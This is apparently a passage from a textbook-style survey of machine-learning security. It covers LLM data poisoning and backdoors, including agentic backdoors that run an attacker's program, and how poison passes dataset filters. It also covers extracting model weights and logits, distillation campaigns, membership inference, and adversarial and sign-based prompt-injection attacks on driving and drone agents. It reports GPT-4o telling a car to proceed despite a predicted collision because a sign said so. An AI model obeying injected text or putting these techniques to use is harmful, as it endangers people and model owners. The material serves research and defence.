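In earlier work on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, typically 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of documents needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset.

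In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models received 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest of these saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that received 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

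They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

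The team found the same pattern with a trigger that switched an existing model from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the chat model attack.

However, the figure of 250 applies only to gibberish, which is one of the easiest behaviours to plant and does little harm. The team didn't give its pretrained models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make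 that page longer.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to train the models to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name.

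The largest model produced the command for 92.7% of test requests, but the team counted a request as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. An average rate of about 8% per attempt could give that figure. By the same measure, the rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, which suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command.

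The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as 250 of Souly's documents contain. Some attacks still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study. A small number of documents may therefore be enough to plant a dangerous backdoor, but the backdoors planted with so little data have so far been unreliable.

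Poison does not always survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training hardly affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. A likely reason is that the first backdoor made models answer harmful requests, which the preference data discourages, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor made them run commands, which has little to do with that data.

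### Whether the poison gets in

In the language model experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. The results show that models learn from it, but an outsider would first have to get it past the crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that comments posted on web pages would get through. They replaced real comments in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

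| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have far less effect. They didn't post on real sites, to avoid harming anyone. They acknowledge that protections against automated posting could make their estimate too high.

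The effect on the models was also small. The team trained models on data in which text favouring one company over a rival made up 0.1% of all tokens. The largest model then preferred that company in 71.5% of test questions, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed gibberish attacks like Souly's but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

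There is some direct evidence that unwanted text passes the filters used on training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb, a public training dataset, for the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. It found one page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with 98.5% confidence. The paper also ran deliberately faulty code from another tool, Poison Fountain, through a reproduction of a code dataset's filters, and 93.6% of it passed. These filters check whether a page looks like normal text or code, so they are unlikely to stop well-written poison. But the Nepenthes page had no trigger, and nobody has shown that it changed any model's behaviour.

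## Experiments that copy models or expose their training data

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data may still be able to copy the model or expose that data through queries.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic model with two inputs has three unknowns, two weights and a bias. Suppose a company sells predictions from a model with w = (2, −3) and b = 0.3, and returns the probability p of class 1. The attacker computes ln(p/(1 − p)) to recover the score w·x + b, so each query gives one linear equation in those unknowns.

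| Query | Probability returned | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.574 | 0.3 | b = 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.909 | 2.3 | First weight = 2.3 − 0.3 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.063 | −2.7 | Second weight = −2.7 − 0.3 = −3 |

Copying a model with d weights takes d + 1 independent queries. The queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not reveal the second weight, because the second input is always 0. The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training set. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals barely protects the model in this example, because the attacker still gets weights of 2.03 and −3.03 and a bias of 0.28.

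Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied two-class logistic models this way with 41 queries on average. They also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, two online prediction services, though only ones they had trained in their own accounts. BigML's decision trees have no such equations to solve, so the team used the exact confidence value in each answer to identify a leaf of the tree, then changed one input at a time to find which values led to a different leaf. They told the affected services about the attacks in February 2016, but the paper doesn't record a response.

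If a service returns only the predicted class, an attacker can train a substitute model on its answers. For linear models, this took 827 queries on average to reach over 99% agreement with the original. Small neural networks were harder to copy. With labels alone, 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement, while about 5,400 queries gave over 99.9% when the service returned probabilities.

A much less accurate substitute can still make evasion easier. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot's team in which substitutes with about 80% accuracy were good enough for transfer attacks.

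Some commercial models are also cheap to imitate. *Can't Hide Behind the API*, a 2024 paper, trained substitutes for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. The data used to train the substitutes cost about $88 from OpenAI's model and $68 from Cohere's.

### The last layer of a language model

Nobody has a practical way to solve for all the weights of a large language model, but the last layer is easier to recover because it is a plain matrix multiplication. Its matrix W turns an internal list of h numbers into a logit for each of l possible tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000, so every list of 32,000 logits is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns. After an attacker has collected logits for about 4,096 random prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of prompts needed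 to reach this point reveals h. A standard matrix decomposition then gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

Commercial services don't return all the logits, but OpenAI's service used to return log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice. They then subtracted the bias and compared the results with that first choice, which gave them four relative logits per query.

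| Target | What the team recovered | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, handwritten digits | Model matching on all tested inputs | 650 | $0.07 |
| Amazon, census data | Model matching on all tested inputs | 1,485 | $0.15 |
| BigML, credit decisions | Exact decision tree | 1,150 | Set by the model's owner |
| OpenAI ada | Last layer | Under 20 million | $4 |
| OpenAI babbage | Last layer | Under 40 million | $12 |
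| OpenAI gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Value of h only | Under 40 million | $200 |

The team estimated that extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the sizes. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to steal the next one. In the LLaMA example, that layer would hold about 131 million of the model's 7 billion parameters, or under 2%. The result matters mainly because the attack recovered exact information from models in commercial use.

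### Claims of copying on a large scale

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers normally use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026, US companies accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. Most of the published figures come from the companies making the accusations.

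Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, WDEZ reported a claim that Alibaba was behind more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reports that Google has described attempts to clone Gemini with up to 100,000 queries.

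OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract the hidden reasoning that its models write before they answer. Users receive this reasoning in encrypted form, and some gave the encrypted block to a model in another conversation and asked the model to decrypt it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users but does not give the number that succeeded. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

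Some support comes from outside the companies. Tom's Hardware also describes how independent researchers got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones, which they could no longer do after the companies acknowledged their report. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese firms of such campaigns, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had named in February.

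The number of exchanges with a model is a poor measure of how much a copy gained from them. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an OpenAI experiment in which, after the first round of training, a student model trained on the exact reasoning usually outperformed one trained only on summaries. After more training, it did better only at the largest amount of computation tested.

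The owner of a copied model loses a trade secret and sales. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains why US law gives only partial protection. A model's weights may be a trade secret, but the answers it gives the public are not secret. The terms of service bind the customer who accepted them, but not someone who buys the answers from that customer. A US appeals court ruled that scraping 43 million insurance quotes from a public website was improper, but it is an open question whether that reasoning covers a paying customer who stays within the service's limits.

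### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Membership inference is a hypothesis test about one record. The null hypothesis is that the record wasn't in the training data, and the attacker rejects it if the model's prediction looks too confident. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags.

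Shokri and colleagues introduced the standard method of membership inference in 2017. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data similar to the target model's, recording which records each was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on training records from their outputs on other records, and applies it to the target's outputs. The method works best against overfitted models, which are much more confident on their training data than on new data.

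But some records are easy, and a model will be confident about them whether it has seen them or not. The likelihood-ratio test, which Nicholas Carlini and others developed for this purpose in 2022, therefore compares each record with itself. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, fits a normal curve to each group's scores, and computes

Λ = p(s | record in the training data) / p(s | record not in the training data),

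where s is the target model's score for the correct class. A high Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. In the following invented example, the target gives two X-rays the same score of 4, a confidence of 98%. The standard deviation is 1 throughout.

| | Ordinary X-ray | Unusual X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from models trained without it | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Average score from models trained with it | 4.5 | 4.0 |
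| Λ | 0.88 | About 3,000 |

The same confidence is slight evidence that the ordinary X-ray was not in the training data, but very strong evidence that the unusual one was. The method's drawback is the computation needed to train many shadow models.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of leak. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and can choose between two attacks.

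| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | 60% | 51% |
| Members flagged | 600 | 20 |
| Non-members flagged | 39,600 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.5% | 67% |

Attack A has the better average accuracy, but its flags are nearly useless. Two thirds of the people Attack B flags were in the training data, even though its average accuracy is barely better than guessing. With the rare-disease model mentioned earlier, Attack B's 20 correct flags would reveal 20 diagnoses. A tester should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

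### Reconstructed records and typical ones

Model inversion searches for the input x that maximises the model's probability for a chosen class. An earlier inversion attack on a face recogniser for 40 people needed about 20,600 queries per face, or over 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then ran the inversion on the copy, which produced equally recognisable faces with a twentieth of the total queries.

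The faces were recognisable because each class contained images of only one person. In a classifier for types of fracture, a class contains images from many patients, so inversion would at best produce a typical fracture of that type. This might reveal something about the training data as a whole, but it wouldn't expose a particular patient.

A reconstruction can be a real record if the model stores or has memorised records. Kernel logistic regression, for example, compares each input with stored training examples. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked such a model with 20 stored digits, solving their equations revealed details of individual digits. They then attacked one that stored all 1,257 training digits, using a copy that could store only ten, and the recovered images resembled the average digit in each class. To establish that a reconstruction is a real record, a tester has to match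 it to one training record and show that a model trained without that record doesn't produce it.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts lung disease from age, postcode and smoking, and an attacker knows a patient's age, postcode and diagnosis but not whether she smokes. In an attribute inference attack, they query the model with her as a smoker and then as a non-smoker, and choose whichever gives her actual diagnosis the higher probability. But someone without the model could also guess that a lung patient smokes. If the attack is right for 72% of patients in the training data and 72% of other patients, its accuracy comes from the general link between smoking and lung disease, not from information about individual training records.

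### Differential privacy

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record can't change the probability of any outcome by much. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^b · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the training method, which must include some randomness, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The privacy budget is usually written as ε, but here it is b because ε already stands for the perturbation budget in evasion attacks.

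Differential privacy with parameters b and δ limits membership inference because the true-positive rate can't exceed e^b times the false-positive rate, plus δ. If δ is negligible and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.27% for b = 1 and 2% for b = 3. For b = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit, so a claim of differential privacy guarantees very little unless the developer states b.

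Differentially private training usually limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. If the limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average gradient is 0.01 for a batch of 100 records but 0.1 for a batch of 10. Small datasets therefore lose more accuracy, and so do rare classes, because their few examples can't outweigh the noise. For example, the model could be most likely to misdiagnose a patient with a rare fracture, whose record could also be the one that most needs protection.

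Differential privacy for training records doesn't prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

### Query limits

Few services could set a query limit low enough to protect a model that can be copied with 41 queries. For larger models, the attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, and OpenAI's July figures average about four requests per user. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would have made little difference in either case.

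The provider therefore has to link accounts that belong to the same operation. Carlini and colleagues point out that this requires recording everyone's queries, which creates its own privacy risk. Honest customers with a lot of work may also run into the limits. The provider can instead return less information, but some applications need the probabilities. In the 2016 tests, rounding them to four or five decimals had no effect on attacks against logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels.

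OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The attacks were adaptive, but OpenAI ran the test internally.

### Testing the fracture classifier with ART

ART can simulate most of these attacks on ordinary classifiers. It includes Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, which train substitute models, and an extraction attack that recovers the weights of small two-layer networks. Its inference module has tools for training shadow models. The module also has a baseline for attribute inference, which predicts the missing value without using the model. ART has no ready-made version of the attack on a language model's last layer.

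The simplest membership attack in ART flags every record that the model classifies correctly as training data. If the fracture classifier in the Infosys study is 99% accurate on both its training X-rays and new ones, the attack flags 99% of each and can't distinguish them. If the classifier's accuracy on new X-rays is 80% instead, the attack's average accuracy across the two groups rises to 59.5%, but it still flags 80% of the patients who weren't in the training data.

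To show a real privacy leak, an ART run would need:

- A reliable list of which X-rays were in the training data, and a comparison set from different patients at the same hospitals. Otherwise the attack may only be detecting a difference between X-ray machines.
- At least 3,000 X-rays in the comparison set. Even with no false positives, a smaller set can't establish with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.
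- A threshold chosen on separate data, and a true-positive rate well above the false-positive rate. Flagging 5% of training X-rays at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be a serious leak, while flagging 0.1% would be no better than chance.
- A control in which the same attack targets a classifier trained without those X-rays. If it still flags 5% of them, the test is picking up something other than membership.

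## Attacks during simulated driving

The Infosys tests on street scenes went no further than the detector's wrong output. In a moving car, a series of decisions follows from that output, and a driving simulator can show the result. Simulated drives put nobody at risk, and researchers can repeat the same journey with and without an attack.

### From a wrong label to a crash

In many driving systems, a tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and keeps that object for a while if the detector misses it. A planner uses the tracked objects, rather than the detections from a single frame, to choose a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The car's movement then changes the next image. As the car approaches a stop sign, for example, the sign grows larger in the image and usually becomes easier to detect.

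In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a tracker that starts to follow a stop sign after four frames with a detection and drops it only after 40 consecutive frames without one. At 20 frames per second, an attack has to hide the sign continuously for two seconds. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that a given run of 40 frames contains no detection is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Even at a success rate of 98%, the chance is only 45%.

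Detection errors matter most shortly before the car has to start braking. A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop, so it can still stop normally if the detector misses the sign at 40 metres but finds it at 25. If the detector loses the sign only in the last ten metres, the car is already braking and the tracker still has the sign in memory.

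An attacker who knew the whole system could aim for a particular error. But *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this knowledge is often unavailable, and many researchers therefore cause arbitrary errors and observe what the car does.

### ART attacks inside the control loop

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) ran four attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) against a driving agent called Learning by Cheating in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent's neural network takes a 384-by-160-pixel image from a front camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It predicts waypoints, the points the car should drive through next, and a simple controller steers towards them. The agent has no separate tracker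 that could compensate for a bad frame.

The attack altered the camera image at every step of the simulation, before the network received it. HopSkipJump and BIM work as described earlier. NewtonFool uses gradients to lower the probability of the original class, and the spatial transformation attack rotates and shifts the image.

The team tested four routes, two in each of two simulated towns. The agent's developers had trained it in Town 1 but not in Town 2. Each town had 50 pedestrians and 15 or 20 other vehicles, and the weather ranged from clear to hard rain. A run ended when the car arrived, collided with something or ran out of time, which happened if it averaged less than 10 km/h. The team ran each route 30 times without an attack and 30 times with each attack.

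| Attack | Settings | Completed, of 120 | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial transformation | Shift up to 80%, rotation up to 160° | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 norm, up to 10 rounds | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | Up to 10 steps, η = 0.01 | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| BIM | ε = 0.2, up to 20 steps of 0.1 | 0 | 120 | 0 | None reached |

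Under BIM, the car turned right at once, left the road and hit something in every run. Under NewtonFool, it couldn't stay in its lane. HopSkipJump did less damage. The car generally followed its route, but the waypoints kept changing direction and the car sometimes steered too little in bends. The results also depended heavily on the difficulty of the route.

| Route | Collisions in 30 runs: no attack | Spatial | HopSkipJump | NewtonFool | BIM |
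|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, one right turn | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| Town 2, one right turn | 2 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Town 1, several turns | 2 | 4 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Town 2, several turns | 13 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

HopSkipJump added only one collision on the easiest route. Even without an attack, the agent crashed in 13 of 30 runs on the hardest route. The 30 runs also provide less evidence than 30 separate journeys would, because the team used the same random seed each time and the other vehicles and pedestrians always started in the same places.

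The spatial transformation result is hard to believe. A rotation of 160 degrees turns the picture almost upside down, and a shift of 80% pushes most of it out of the frame. An agent that sees only through that camera could hardly drive as well as before. It seems more likely that ART returned most images with little or no change. The attack searches for a rotation and shift that alter the predicted class, but this agent predicts waypoints, not classes. Piazzesi and colleagues put it in ART's wrapper for classifiers and don't explain what counted as a class. If no transformation changed this "class", the attack may have left the image alone. For the same reason, it is unclear what change in the output HopSkipJump and NewtonFool were searching for, although both clearly affected the driving.

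The successful attacks weren't necessarily subtle. With a budget of 0.2, BIM can change each pixel value by up to 51 of 255 levels, which is twice the Infosys limit and more than six times the common benchmark budget. The study has no control with random noise of the same strength. It did test random software faults by setting one randomly chosen neuron to a random value between −1,000 and 1,000, and the car crashed in 16 of 20 runs. The agent is so fragile that crashing it may not require a carefully computed attack.

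Piazzesi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would also have to intercept the images on their way from the camera to the processor, usually along a cable, and they consider such attacks very difficult at present. Speed is another obstacle. With the team's settings, a full HopSkipJump run takes over 2,000 queries per frame. The simulator can hold the car still until the attack finishes, but a real car would keep moving in the meantime.

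### Measuring what the car does

Piazzesi and colleagues had to rewrite part of the agent so that ART could run it on an image alone, with the speed and command supplied separately. In *S-RAF*, Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) list ART among existing toolkits, which they call impracticable for whole driving agents. The CARLA study shows that ART can be connected to such an agent, but the puzzle over classes supports their general point.

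Omeiza and colleagues used CARLA to test driving agents against natural problems rather than attacks, such as a dirty lens, a failed laser beam or a pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place. They scored each agent by multiplying the share of the route it completed by a penalty for infractions. This score is convenient for ranking agents but can hide the harm an attack causes. For example, a car that stops safely halfway gets the same score as one that finishes the route with a penalty of 0.5.

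Separate counts for each type of violation are more informative. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on end-to-end agents, counts collisions, red-light violations and stop-sign violations separately. It also records whether the car strayed more than 30 metres from its route or was blocked for over 180 seconds. Its collision counts aren't comparable with those from the 2022 study, where each run stopped at the first collision.

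### Attacks placed in the scene

Most attackers can't reach the camera cable, but they could put up a sign. Piazzesi and colleagues left out adversarial patches because adding them would have required editing the objects in the simulated world. Several other tools do this. CARLA-GeAR uses CARLA to generate sets of images with patches in the scene, for testing vision models. *Demo*, by Lan, Choong and colleagues, presents CARLA-A3, which renders adversarial traffic signs in different weather and measures how an object detector responds. Each patch can appear on the same sign in the same scene, which makes it easy to compare patches fairly. However, CARLA-A3 scores only the detector, so it can't show whether a car would stop.

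PASS, the platform that Shen and colleagues built, runs the whole driving system, from the detector to the brakes. It can place objects in the scene, tamper with sensor data or replace parts of the driving software. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further by connecting a CARLA simulation to physical vehicles, so that the simulator's commands also move a real vehicle.

| Tool | Where the attack enters | What it measures | Attack results in its paper |
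|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA-A3 | Traffic signs in the scene | Detector output | None |
| PASS | Scene, sensors or software | Stopping, violations and detector output | Three stop-sign attacks |
| MetAdv | Camera images, painted objects and other vehicles' behaviour | Driving, human takeovers and drivers' physiological signals | None |

MetAdv includes 23 attacks on sensor data and 10 on physical objects, and Liu and colleagues list two laboratory vehicles and five commercial models that it supports. These capabilities aren't evidence that any of the attacks would endanger any of those vehicles.

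All these tools rely on simulated camera images resembling real ones. Shen and colleagues tested this by driving past an adversarial stop sign 20 times on a closed road at 10 mph and comparing the detector's confidence with that in a simulated drive. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider good enough. If confidence rose as the car approached the sign in both settings, the test would be weak, because the results would correlate even if the simulator rendered the sticker badly. Comparing the results at fixed distances would be stricter.

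### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Shen and colleagues surveyed research on attacks and defences for self-driving systems and found that only about a quarter of the work had tested how the whole vehicle behaved. For camera-based object detection, the figure was 7.4%. They then used PASS to test three published attacks that hide stop signs, at speeds from 10 to 30 mph.

Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, made it run the stop sign every time at 10 mph in two of three versions of the driving software, but never at higher speeds. At 15 mph and above, the detector missed the sign in more than 99% of frames within the last 10 metres, but the car still stopped in every run because the tracker had registered the sign earlier and hadn't yet dropped it. In two seconds a car covers about 9 metres at 10 mph but 22 metres at 25 mph, so at higher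 speeds the attack has to start working from much further away.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, got a similar result with a method that relied less on simulated images. They printed adversarial stop signs, filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found them. In the simulator, they deleted detections at random to match those rates. Five combinations of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45% per frame, but none caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

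Part of the explanation is that the success rates were inflated. The reported rate for the YOLO v2 detector was 71.2%, averaged over nine ranges of distance. But YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the sticker added less than five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which a missed sign would change what the car did. The table compares the original and redesigned versions. A dash marks a case the team left out because the car did not obey the unaltered sign at that speed.

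| Detector | Success per frame, original | Violations, original | Success per frame, redesigned | Violations, redesigned: 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower success rate per frame than the original attack on YOLO v2, yet it made the car run the sign in every test at 35 mph. The average success rate over all frames is therefore a poor predictor of danger and can either overstate or understate it.

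The zeros in the table also depend on how long the tracker keeps an object after the detector stops seeing it. Apollo and Autoware, two well-known driving systems, have settings that drop an object after six and five missed frames, respectively. With these settings and gentle braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% and 50% of runs at 35 mph, respectively. Dropping objects sooner clears false detections faster, but it also makes real signs easier to hide.

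Pedestrians were at greater risk than the first stop-sign results suggest. When a published T-shirt pattern was digitally pasted onto video of a person, an average of 47% of simulated runs ended in a collision. With the redesigned version, 82% did. The comparison doesn't include the same person in ordinary clothes, so it's unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

Both kinds of test may understate the danger in one respect. Wang and colleagues decided at random, frame by frame, whether the detector missed the sign. On a road, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so misses probably come in long runs, which cause a tracker to drop an object.

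### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A sign can mislead such a model because the model may treat the words on it as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection through a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on a driving agent, two drone tasks and a miniature car. The attacker could query the model and knew the task and the system prompt, but had no access to the model's parameters.

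The driving agent, DriveLM, takes images from six cameras, answers a series of questions about them and chooses an action such as braking or turning left. The team added signs digitally to stored photographs of real streets. With GPT-4o as the model, the agent chose the action the attacker wanted 81.8% of the time on the photographs used to design the signs. The table gives the results for photographs not used in the design, and for the miniature car. InternVL is a smaller model that anyone can download.

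| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

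GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. InternVL's lower figures do not show that it is safer, because it often chose the dangerous action even with no sign in view. On DriveLM, the sign raised that rate by only 18 points, and the uncertainty in the rates with and without the sign is nearly as large.

Only the landing task had a closed-loop test, in which the model's answers controlled the vehicle. In a simulated city, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when neither had a sign. When the team put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe to land, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

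For the miniature car, the team printed the signs and placed a second small vehicle in the car's path, so the correct command was to stop. They varied the light and the sign's position, photographed the scene with the car's camera and recorded the model's command for each photograph. This is better evidence than a test with digitally added signs, because the text had to work after being printed and photographed. However, the success rates are based on the model's commands rather than on actual collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide with something if it moved forward, but told it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

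These agents differ significantly from cars on sale. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and Burbano and colleagues did not train them for driving. They argue that commercial autonomous vehicles allow such models, but they cite the documentation for PX4, software used mainly in drones. A carmaker that used a vision-language model would probably train it on driving data and keep a separate emergency braking system that doesn't read signs. Burbano and colleagues tested neither and left the effect of driving-specific training to future work.

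A car has to obey some of the words it sees, including those on a sign held up by a road worker, so filtering out all text isn't a good solution. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the agent has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. They propose other defences for future work, such as filters that detect injected commands and training that discourages the model from reading text in images, but they tested none of these.

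## Road tests with printed signs, light and production cars

Simulators generate both the sign and the camera image, so they can't confirm that a printed pattern still works when a real camera photographs it from a passing car. The best-known physical test is a 2017 experiment with stickers on a stop sign. It did not use a self-driving car, although technology sites and magazines reported it as a way to trick such cars.

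### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked two image classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common US road signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. With white-box access to both, the team tried to make them classify a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. They tried a printed poster of a subtly altered stop sign, and black-and-white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art.

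For the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An image counted as a success only if the classifier had read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position, a check that many later tests lack. For the drive-by test, the team fixed a phone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove past at up to 20 mph and used every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the classifier read as the chosen speed limit.

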